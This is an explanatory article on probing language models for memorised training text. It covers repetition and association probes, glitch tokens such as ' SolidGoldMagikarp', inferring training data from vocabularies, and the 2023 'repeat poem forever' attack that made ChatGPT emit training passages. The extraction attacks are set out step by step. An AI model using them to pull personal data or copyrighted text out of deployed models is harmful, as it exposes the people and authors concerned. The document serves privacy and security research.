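# Repeated-token and association probes of language models, and what they show about memorised training text

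## What the probes do and what counts as memorisation

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the program predicts well what comes next across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Much of the model's output is new, but some of it matches the training text word for word, and researchers have found several kinds of prompt that bring out such passages. In a repetition probe, they ask the model to repeat a word or part of a word, once or many times, or give it a prompt that already contains the repetition. In an association probe, they give the model a cue from the training text, such as a person's name or the first line of a novel, and check whether it produces what accompanied that cue there.

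An early example appears in Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020). Given the prompt "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg...", OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) output a long block of text that included a real person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address, all of which were in its training data.

Nobody outside the company can inspect the training data of most commercial models. If a deployed model answers an odd prompt with text that also appears on the internet, its weights may hold that text. But the model may also have copied the text from the prompt, or continued a pattern that any competent model would continue. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

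### Tokens and sampling

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols listed in a fixed vocabulary. Vocabulary sizes vary widely. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives 32,016 entries for Meta's CodeLlama, 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. Different vocabularies also split the same text differently. One sample of program code in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) takes 430 tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary and 257 with GPT-NeoX-20B's, so a result "at 50 tokens" does not refer to a fixed amount of text.

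Some vocabulary entries stand for no text. Document-boundary tokens mark where one training document ends and the next begins. The beginning-of-sequence token opens an input, and a model that receives only this token will start a new document. Chat products also need tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, and the 201,088-entry vocabulary described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes some used only for that purpose.

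For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one entry, the program appends it to the sequence, and the computation starts again. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the example of the word "Harry", which the same model may follow with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another.

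Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, apart from small effects of hardware and numerical precision. Random sampling instead draws each token according to its probability. The temperature T rescales the model's raw scores, so that a token with score y gets a probability proportional to e^(y/T). At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, and temperatures close to zero approach greedy decoding. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.

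### The probability of a whole passage

The probability that a model outputs a particular passage x₁, …, xₙ after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in place:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | p) = P(x₁ | p) × P(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | p, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Products of this kind shrink quickly. Fifty tokens at a probability of 0.99 each give about 0.61, but fifty at 0.9 give about 0.005, and a hundred at 0.9 give less than 0.00003. A long passage keeps a noticeable probability only if the model gives nearly every token a probability close to 1. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, argue that when a passage of training text has such a probability, the model has almost always memorised it. They count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability is at least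 0.1 per cent, which requires an average (strictly, a geometric mean) of about 87 per cent per token.

A tester who has the model's weights can measure such a probability without repeated sampling, by running the model once over the known text and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token. Commercial interfaces often withhold these probabilities, leaving the tester to judge by the outputs alone.

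Whether a test finds memorised text can depend on the decoding procedure. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show this with a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The correct next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output never returned to the original. A test using a single greedy run would therefore have counted the passage as not memorised. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1 produced the complete 50-token continuation with a probability of 16.2 per cent, so one success would take about six attempts on average. By their formula for repeated attempts, 17 runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

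### Base models and assistants

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes pre-training as the stage that builds a model's general background knowledge from large amounts of data, usually from the internet, and fine-tuning as the later stages that refine the model for its intended tasks. A base model has only been pre-trained, and when given the first half of a paragraph, it writes the second half. An assistant such as ChatGPT has also been fine-tuned, and it treats the same text as a message to answer.

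Tests that supply an opening and wait for the continuation suit base models, which is why Cooper and colleagues used them for their book experiments. A production model, which users reach through a product or paid interface, may have been fine-tuned to decline some requests, and filters may inspect the prompt or the output. Lemley and Cooper point out that such a system may never return a text to its users even though the underlying model has memorised it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested the model behind ChatGPT by the usual methods, and it appeared to have memorised almost nothing until they told it to repeat one word forever. A production model's failure to return a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised it.

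### Memorisation, extraction and membership

The literature uses the terms membership, memorisation and extraction, which are easy to confuse. A sequence is a member of the training set if the set contains that sequence or a near-duplicate of it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines memorisation as the model assigning an unusually high probability to a specific training sequence, which indicates that the weights encode information about it. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised sequence by prompting it.

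A valid extraction shows that the model memorised the text, and therefore that the text was in its training data. A failed extraction does not show that the text was absent from training, because models memorise only a small part of what they are trained on. Nor does it show that the model has not memorised the text, because some memorised text does not come out under any prompt that testers have tried.

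"Memorised" covers a wide range of cases. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), GPT-2 completes an address on Main Street in San Francisco with a correct zip code, 94107. The model has in some sense memorised the code, but nobody would call that a leak. The paper therefore grades memorisation by the number of training documents, k, that contain the string, and calls it "k-eidetic" memorisation. The text of the MIT software licence, which GPT-2 also reproduces, occurs thousands of times in its training data. A person's contact details from a single web page are at the other end of the range.

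### Discoverable and extractable memorisation

The most common test starts with text known to be in the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of training data that contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model receives the first four words and produces the right digits under greedy decoding, the string counts as memorised. Nasr and colleagues call this "discoverable memorisation", because the tester supplies the true prefix. They reserve "extractable memorisation" for text that an adversary can obtain without access to the training set.

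The standard test splits 100 tokens of training text into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The text counts as memorised if the model, given the prefix, reproduces the suffix token for token. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure both in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens came to 127 characters on average, or about 25 words. A suffix with a semicolon in place of a comma fails the test, although most researchers would now count such a near-verbatim sequence as memorised too.

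Nasr and colleagues applied the same 50-token length to free-running output and gave an empirical reason for it. They looked for accidental overlaps between the largest public training sets and news articles written after those sets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

A short prefix can miss much of the memorised text that a longer one recovers. For the six-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open model, Carlini and colleagues recovered 33 per cent of the suffixes in their sample with a 50-token prefix and 65 per cent with a 450-token prefix. They deliberately filled the sample with text that occurs many times in the training data, so these figures don't estimate how much of the whole training set the model memorised, which they put at at least 1 per cent. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*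 (2026) keeps the prefix and suffix fixed and changes only what comes before the prefix: nothing, related text or deliberately irrelevant text.

Discoverable memorisation is a reasonable guide to what an attacker can recover, but not a strict upper limit, even though the tester has the best possible cue, the true prefix. Nasr and colleagues checked this on the same GPT-Neo model by prompting it with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generating several hundred billion tokens. The output contained only 35 per cent of the sequences that the true prefix had produced, but it also contained memorised sequences that the true prefix had failed to produce.

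### The GPT-2 attack of 2020

The first large demonstration, by Carlini and colleagues, did not use true prefixes because they did not have the training data. OpenAI had published GPT-2 but not the 40 gigabytes of web text it was trained on. They generated three sets of 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each. For one set, they gave the model only the beginning-of-sequence token. For another, they used a temperature that fell from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, to make the openings more varied. For the third, they started each sample with five to ten tokens of ordinary web text. They ranked each set by six measures meant to flag memorised text and drew 100 candidates from each of the 18 rankings.

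That left 1,800 candidates. One of four authors searched the web by hand for each candidate and marked it as memorised if a non-trivial part matched a page exactly. OpenAI then compared the candidates with the training data. These checks confirmed 604 distinct passages as memorised, including news reports, licences and error logs. Thirty-two contained contact details, half of them for private individuals, and 35 consisted of random-looking characters such as machine-generated identifiers.

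The 604 passages make up a third of the candidates, but the authors had picked these candidates because they looked memorised, so the figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-2 emits training text. When the authors ranked samples by GPT-2's own confidence, only 9 of 100 candidates in the first set and 3 of 100 in the temperature set were memorised. The model gave equally high probabilities to "I love you" repeated many times and to the numbers from 1 to 100. Comparing the model's score with that of zlib, an ordinary file compressor that also handles repetition well, raised the number memorised to 59 and 46, and to 67 in the set that started from web text.

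### What goes in, and what a match can mean

The later probes vary mainly in what they feed to the model.

| Probe | What the model receives | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Single odd token | A request to repeat one unusual vocabulary entry | A failure to repeat it, which suggests that the entry was rare or absent in training |
| Long repetition | One word many times over, or an instruction to repeat it without end | Divergence, the point where the repetition stops, and training text in what follows |
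| Name or identifier | A person's name, or part of a string that researchers planted in the training data | The phone number, address or remaining characters that stood next to it |
| Opening of a text | The first words of a known document | The true continuation, for 50 tokens or for a whole book |

When a model fails to repeat an odd token, that is evidence about its vocabulary, not about any stored passage. In all the other cases, the tester gets output that matches known text and has to rule out more ordinary explanations than memorisation.

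Copying text from the prompt does not count as memorisation. Carlini and colleagues noticed that, under their own definition, a model that obeys the instruction "Repeat the following sentence" would count as having memorised any sentence it was given. They avoided the problem by keeping prompts short. Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with ChatGPT, which repeats a line from *Star Trek* on request and repeats newly written prose just as faithfully. The repeated words in a repetition probe are therefore not evidence of memorisation, and only the text after the divergence is of interest. If a product searches the web before it answers, the pages it fetches are also part of the prompt.

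A model may also guess the right text by following a pattern. It can continue a number series it never saw in training, and if the prompt gives a person's name and employer, it can guess an email address of the usual form without any memory of that person. More broadly, a model can complete stock phrases and legal boilerplate because they are predictable. Carlini and colleagues roughly estimated the effect of such guessing by giving their test passages to GPT-2, which had a different training set. It completed about 6 per cent of them, against 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the passages. The passages GPT-2 completed were largely number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Some may also have been web text that appeared in both training sets, in which case guesswork accounts for less than the 6 per cent.

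Six per cent is an average over one sample, however, and cannot show whether a particular passage was memorised. The tester also needs to know how predictable that passage was, which is why testers make matched comparisons with text that the model cannot have been trained on. Random strings are easier to judge because nobody can work out a 128-bit identifier from the words around it. If a model outputs the right one and the prompt did not contain it, the model must have memorised it.

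## Tokens that models cannot repeat

The best-known odd token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single entry, including the opening space, in the vocabulary that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked to repeat it in early 2023, ChatGPT replied "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), explain that they found such entries while studying embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents vocabulary entries. Entries with similar uses normally have similar embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the entry nearest the centre of each. The same few strings kept turning up, whatever the cluster was about.

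When asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", ChatGPT answered "182", and for " guiActiveUn" it answered " reception". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 answered some requests with "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information", and others with insults or a different odd string. Even at temperature 0, the answers often changed from one run to the next. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several next tokens had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

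They then tested all 50,257 entries with requests of this kind and kept 374 that caused trouble. For 241 of these, the only problem was that the token was a word fragment that rarely stands alone. ChatGPT, for example, returned "bsite" as "website". The other 133, which people soon began to call glitch tokens, produced stranger results.

GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, do not follow instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins gave them a pattern to continue. Each prompt contained three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a test string with the copy left blank. They tested 85 anomalous tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

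| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated (of 85) | Words repeated (of 100) | Nonsense strings repeated (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

The nonsense strings are the more useful comparison because the models copied nearly all of them, despite almost certainly never having seen them in training either. A random string is split into several short, familiar tokens, which the model can copy one by one. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token, and nothing in the input shows the letters inside it. The failure therefore comes from the vocabulary entry, since an unfamiliar string is not enough to cause it.

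### How an entry misses its training

Developers normally fix the vocabulary before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with a vocabulary of single bytes. It counts neighbouring pairs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Because it chooses pairs only by frequency, a username that occurs often enough in the sample gets its own entry, just as a common word does.

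The developers then train the model, often on a different and much larger collection of text. If that collection lacks the pages with the username, or a filter has removed them, the username still has its vocabulary entry but rarely appears in the training text.

An entry can also go unused when both stages use the same text. Byte-pair encoding had to build " TheNitrome" before it could build " TheNitromeFan", and it keeps such intermediate pieces as entries. The tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) then uses the longer entry wherever the full name occurs, so it rarely uses the fragment. In OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data, the token " practition" occurs only 13 times, mostly in misspellings, because "practitioner" and "practitioners" have their own entries.

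### Shared and separate embeddings

A model needs embeddings at both ends. At the input, it looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt. At the output, it compares its final internal vector h with an output embedding uᵢ for every entry i, and the score of that entry is the product uᵢ · h. Training then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. In the simplest form of training, one step changes each output embedding by

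Δuᵢ = η (cᵢ − pᵢ) h

where η is the step size, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to entry i, and cᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. For an entry that never occurs, cᵢ is always 0, so every step moves its output embedding away from h. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that all unused entries therefore drift in a similar direction, and the model learns to give every one of them a very low score.

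If a token does not occur in the training text, the model never looks up its input embedding, so prediction errors do not change it. The embedding stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, which steadily reduces all weights during training.

GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, so training barely changes the input vector of an unused token. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so training changes an unused token's vector a great deal, but only in ways that make the model less likely to output the token. Neither model's vector carries information about how the string is spelled or used. This explains both parts of the failure, because the model cannot identify the token in the prompt and has also learned not to produce it.

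Distance from the centre of all the embeddings is a less reliable way to identify glitch tokens than it first seemed. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the centre, against an average of 1.003 for all entries. Glitch tokens are also close to the centre in GPT2-small, but in GPT2-xl they are among the farthest from it, and the nearest entries are everyday words such as " It" and " That". Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that GPT2-xl repeated more glitch tokens than the other models did, and suggested that closeness to the centre might hinder repetition.

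Three models are too few to settle this, and GPT2-xl still failed on half the tokens. Both GPT-2 models share their embeddings between input and output, yet their glitch tokens lie at opposite extremes. Sharing alone therefore does not determine the position either. Differences in the embeddings' starting values might determine it, as Rumbelow and Watkins also suggested. If so, a token's odd position is a by-product of poor training and need not cause the errors.

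Closeness to the centre does explain how the glitch tokens were found. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a point near the centre is among the nearest neighbours of many other points, an effect known as hubness. A glitch token's closeness to an ordinary word is therefore no sign that their meanings are related.

### Systematic detection

Land and Bartolo used these differences to build a detection method for models whose weights are public. They first set aside entries that ordinary text can never produce. They found these by converting each entry to text and back and checking whether the same entry returned.

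They then ranked the remaining entries by how untrained their embeddings looked. For models with separate embeddings, they used the length of the input embedding, because weight decay leaves unused ones short. For models with shared embeddings, they averaged the output embeddings of entries known to be unused and measured how far the direction of every other embedding differed from that average:

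distance(i) = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

A small distance means that training has pushed entry i the same way as the known unused ones.

Finally, they tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. If the expected token's probability stayed below 1 per cent on every prompt, they counted the token as confirmed.

For one open model, OLMo v1.7, the ranking agreed closely with the number of times each token occurred in the training data. The final test flagged 191 of the 49,575 entries in OLMo's whole vocabulary, compared with 175 when it was run on only the top 2 per cent of the ranking.

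| Model | Where its vocabulary came from | Entries | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | Taken from GPT-2 | 50,295 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training collection | 50,277 | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 / 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from GPT-4's | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 |
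| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from GPT-4's | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 |

The counts support this explanation. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same collection for the vocabulary and the model, has only ten confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo adopted that vocabulary but was trained on other data, and it has 178. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three have it in their vocabulary. Whether an entry is a glitch token therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the vocabulary.

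The exact counts need some caution because they also reflect the model's size and training settings. Google's Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed entries and Gemma 7B only 800, although both use the same vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass their test but still cause errors in ordinary use.

The researchers could test closed models only by asking them to repeat strings. All the OpenAI models they tried from before GPT-4o mishandled many of the candidate tokens they had found in open models with the same vocabulary. One of Mistral's closed models could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2, which fitted earlier indications that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2. Glitch tokens can therefore help to identify a model's vocabulary, and perhaps the model it was derived from, when its maker discloses neither.

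Testers continue to find new cases by simply asking models to repeat a string. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In January 2025, testers asked the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, to repeat a given string and nothing else. Willison reports in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* that the models took " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

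### Where the strings came from

Several of the oddest entries are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post the whole numbers in order, one per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo and Smartstocks appear on its list of top contributors. The string " davidjl" probably comes from the user davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison.

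Other entries match program code and logs. "quickShip", "inventoryQuantity" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are field names in the page code of an online shop. " externalToEVA" comes from files for the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and " Leilan" is a character in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

The text used to build GPT-2's vocabulary evidently contained a lot of material that wasn't prose. The forum names may have appeared so often because of the users' own comments, copies of the leaderboard, or both. The usual explanation is that a filter removed such pages after the vocabulary was built but before the model was trained. OpenAI has not published the text, so this remains an inference from the model's behaviour.

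The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for program code, published the data they used to build its vocabulary, so the sources of its tokens can be traced. Land and Bartolo traced several long glitch tokens to a single document that repeated dummy text without spaces to show how long a Java variable name can be. Swiss German words such as "Ostschwizertütsch" came from one file of word-game solutions. A string can therefore enter the vocabulary because one document repeats it, even if it is not common across the web.

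### Failure to repeat is not recall

ChatGPT's answer of "distribute" to the glitch token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is strange because the model learned so little about the token. The answer does not come from a training document in which one followed the other. Glitch tokens differ in this way from ordinary words, which a model can repeat many times before it diverges and sometimes outputs real passages from its training data.

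In one respect, glitch tokens are evidence against memorisation. A glitch token's presence in the vocabulary shows that the string was frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary, but the model's failure to repeat it suggests that it was rare in the training text. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised a passage containing it.

Some failures do reflect something the model learned about the token. ChatGPT answered "182" when asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", perhaps because the username appears near numbers on a counting forum, although one number is weak evidence. In a clearer case, GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", which is a single token in its vocabulary, and returned a Malayalam word for "people". It had apparently learned roughly what the token means but could not reproduce it. Even so, such an association does not reproduce any particular training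 passage.

### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

GPT-4o, released in 2024, has a new vocabulary that later OpenAI models share. Journalists soon noted that many of its Chinese entries were phrases from spam, gambling and pornographic websites. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports the view of Tianle Cai, then a doctoral student at Princeton, that OpenAI may not have cleaned its Chinese data properly.

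Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had six experts classify the entries with more than two Chinese characters. The experts judged 773 entries, or 46.6 per cent, "polluted", including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to adult content. The category is broader than spam, since it also covers phrases such as "watch online".

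The study found no polluted entries in GPT-4's vocabulary and suggested that this might be a sign of cleaner data, but the inference is weak. Llama 3 extends GPT-4's vocabulary, and the six polluted entries the study found there make up 5.77 per cent of its long Chinese entries, which implies only about 104 in total. GPT-4's vocabulary can hardly contain more, so it had little room for spam phrases however much spam the training text contained.

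Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to repeat and explain the entries. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0 per cent of the normal Chinese tokens and 54.2 per cent of the polluted ones. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 96.7 and 51.7 per cent. GPT-4-turbo repeated everything in both groups correctly. Its vocabulary lacks the polluted entries, so it receives the same phrases in shorter pieces, much as GPT-2 received the nonsense strings.

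When the newer models failed, they tended to output other polluted phrases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such phrases appeared side by side in the pre-training data but were missing from the later stages of training. As an example, they show a Chinese news page from mC4, a public web collection, where one gambling phrase appears 67 times at the top and bottom. One page from a public collection is weak evidence about GPT-4o's training, but the suggestion would explain why the models learned which phrases go together without learning to explain or repeat them.

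### From the vocabulary to the training data

The vocabulary also allows estimates of quantity. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent pairs first, so an entry's position gives a rough indication of how often it occurred. Zhang and colleagues built vocabularies from public collections and fitted a curve of the form

F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ

where F is the frequency of the entry at position i and the constants a and b come from the fit. Because the points scatter widely, they fitted an upper and a lower limit as well as a median.

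The limits transferred well between three of the four collections, where they contained the true frequency in at least 96 per cent of cases. For the fourth, Dolma, limits fitted on the other collections did so in only 60 to 69 per cent of cases. The method gave an estimate that 3.13 per cent of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted, compared with a true figure of 2.14 per cent.

For GPT-4o they chose the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, entry 185,946 in the vocabulary, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5 per cent of the Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate and built a new vocabulary, the name was at position 181,497, so a share of 0.5 per cent can produce a position close to the observed one. Other mixtures might too, such as one in which a few pages repeat the name far more often.

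They also report that the name occurs about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello", which is entry 188,633. But according to their curve, entries so close together should have nearly equal counts. The formula they cite weights each entry by its length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which would account for almost all of the difference. The ratio therefore seems to measure the amount of text rather than the number of occurrences.

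Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of the merges to estimate the proportions of broad categories in the text, such as languages. They take a sample of each category and apply the published merges to it one at a time. At every step t, the pair that the tokenizer merged next, mₜ, must have been the most frequent pair in the whole mixture. If αⱼ is the unknown share of category j and nⱼ(m) the frequency of pair m in its sample at that step, then for every other pair m

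Σⱼ αⱼ nⱼ(mₜ) ≥ Σⱼ αⱼ nⱼ(m)

Thousands of merges give a very large number of such inequalities, and a standard optimisation method finds the shares that best fit them. This works only if the samples resemble the original sources.

A narrower aim is to find out whether one particular dataset was in the text. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, argue that only rare strings help with this. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to get a vocabulary entry, and the dataset contains it 400 times. If the rest of the text contains it 10,000 times, the entry will exist with or without the dataset. If the rest contains it 700 times, the entry will exist only if the dataset was included. Outsiders don't know these background counts, so Jain and colleagues estimate them by building 8 to 20 comparison vocabularies from similar data, some with the dataset and some without.

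On average, the method separated included from excluded datasets better than the strongest earlier method. With small vocabularies, however, it sometimes did worse when the false-alarm rate was limited to 1 per cent. A low false-alarm rate matters most if someone wants to use the result as an accusation.

All these methods describe the text used to build the vocabulary. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) says only that this text is "often correlated" with the model's training data, and glitch tokens are cases where the two differ. The difference grows when a model uses an older vocabulary. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use an extended version of the GPT-4o vocabulary, so it cannot reveal anything about text the company collected after that vocabulary was built. OpenAI also states that it filtered the gpt-oss pre-training data for harmful content, which the vocabulary cannot show either.

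A tester has to query a model to learn what text reached it in training. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) does this for gpt-oss and GPT-5. It finds about 936 vocabulary entries with very short embeddings, mostly reserved tokens and bytes that valid text never contains, which probably went unused in training. Many Chinese spam phrases have unusually long embeddings. The paper prompts each model four times to translate each of 50 such Chinese entries and name its language.

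GPT-5 handled some of these tokens correctly every time, including the name of a Chinese military website and a phrase about opening a lottery account. A single token does not reveal its spelling, so a model that translates it reliably must have learned about it from training text, which is good evidence that the text contained the phrase. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the phrase was absent. The long embeddings weaken that evidence further, because weight decay should have shortened them if the tokens had never appeared in training. A reader of the analysis objected that too many factors affect an embedding's length for it to be conclusive.

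Recognising a phrase also does not show where a model learned it. GPT-5 could have learned a pornographic phrase from a list of terms for content filters to block, without training on the website that used the phrase. Some pages on GitHub, the code-hosting site, are such lists, and phrases with more GitHub search results tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448).

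## Asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever

ChatGPT could repeat an ordinary word such as "poem" correctly several hundred times. In July 2023, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that it sometimes then stopped repeating the word and produced surprising text. He and his colleague Nicholas Carlini confirmed that some of this text came from the model's training data. Several other people found the same behaviour in early August but did not realise where the text came from. The team told OpenAI on 30 August, waited the customary 90 days, and in November published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

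Nasr, Rando and colleagues revised some of the figures for a peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025). By then the original attack no longer worked on ChatGPT. However, Ahmed and colleagues concluded from experiments in August and September 2025 that extraction remains a risk for production models.

### Ordinary prompts found almost nothing

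The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, through OpenAI's paid interface. They first adapted the usual attack on base models, which gives the model five random tokens from Wikipedia and lets it continue. This can't be done directly with a chat model, because the software places the user's message inside a conversation template and the model starts writing only after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. So they asked the model to write the five tokens and then continue.

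In one example, ChatGPT copied the tokens in the prompt and added a greeting and an offer of help. In another, the researchers prompted it with the start of a passage about the BBC, cut off just before the number of staff. ChatGPT responded that the user had not provided complete information, although the researchers later showed that it had memorised the passage.

Prompts with random tokens produced 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02 per cent of those tokens were part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in a large collection of web text. The researchers gave five-token snippets directly to other models, and nearly all of those models copied far more.

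| Model | Type | Tokens in copied 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | Base model | 1.438% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Follows instructions, not tuned for conversation | 0.852% |
| LLaMA 65B | Base model | 0.789% |
| Mistral 7B | Base model | 0.515% |
| GPT-Neo 6B | Base model | 0.220% |
| OPT 1.3B | Base model | 0.031% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat model | 0.02% |

Some of these differences come from the web collection, not the models. The collection contains the training data of RedPajama and GPT-Neo, so a search can find nearly everything they copy, but it contains only an unknown part of the other models' training data. Incomplete coverage is unlikely to explain the gap between the two OpenAI models, which probably share most of their training data.

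Either gpt-3.5-turbo had memorised very little, or its tuning as a chat assistant kept it from reproducing what it had memorised. Larger models tend to memorise more, so very little memorisation would suggest a very small model. Nasr and colleagues considered such a small model unlikely because gpt-3.5-turbo performed so well. They also pointed to the instruct model, presumably of similar size, which copied training text about 40 times as often.

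### The repeated word

The 2025 version of the prompt tells the model to repeat a word forever and then gives "poem" 50 times. The model repeated the word several hundred times before it diverged. The word "forever" was not essential, since the model often diverged after fewer than 200 repetitions.

Most of what followed was nonsense or fluent text that the model had made up. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* includes a full transcript for the word "book". After the repetitions, the output reads like a series of book blogs, with publication details, star ratings and requests to buy the blogger a coffee. One plot summary describes a heroine torn between a man named Fowler and a soldier also named Fowler, so a reviewer probably didn't write it.

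The same transcript contains text that does appear on the web. One match is the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but", which many people could have written independently. Another is a biography of a fantasy author that lists four series and a collection of stories, with volume titles or a collaborator's name in brackets after each series. The researchers thought the short phrase was probably a coincidence and the biography was very unlikely to be one. To make this distinction across thousands of outputs, they needed a fixed rule and a body of text to search.

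### Searching nine terabytes of text

OpenAI has not published the training data, so the researchers assembled a substitute from four public collections that other developers had used to train language models. They removed duplicate documents, which left about 9 terabytes.

| Collection | Size |
|---|---|
| The Pile | 400 GB |
| RefinedWeb | 1,080 GB |
| RedPajama | 2,240 GB |
| Dolma | 5,600 GB |

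Reading through all this text for every output would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In "banana", the strings starting at positions 0 to 5 are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a". In alphabetical order these are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the suffix array is 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2.

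Any string that occurs in a text is the beginning of one of these suffixes. A program can therefore find the string by checking the middle of the sorted list, deciding which half must contain it, and repeating the step on that half. Searching a single list for 9 trillion characters would take about 43 steps. The researchers' list took up 45 terabytes, too much for the memory of one machine, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building the list and running every search in the study took three weeks on one large machine.

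They counted an output as memorised if it contained a run of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the collection. This threshold was twice the length of the longest accidental overlap they had found with later news articles.

In an appendix, the researchers call the 50-token rule "somewhat arbitrary", since another length would have given a different total. They tried several lengths, and the overall trends stayed the same. If one model had memorised more than another at 50 tokens, it had also memorised more at 40 or 100.

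A second rule required the matching text to have high entropy, meaning it had to be varied enough to be hard to predict. This removed repeated spaces and lists of numbers. The rule also makes sense for a repetition attack, because some web page may well contain the word "poem" 50 times in a row.

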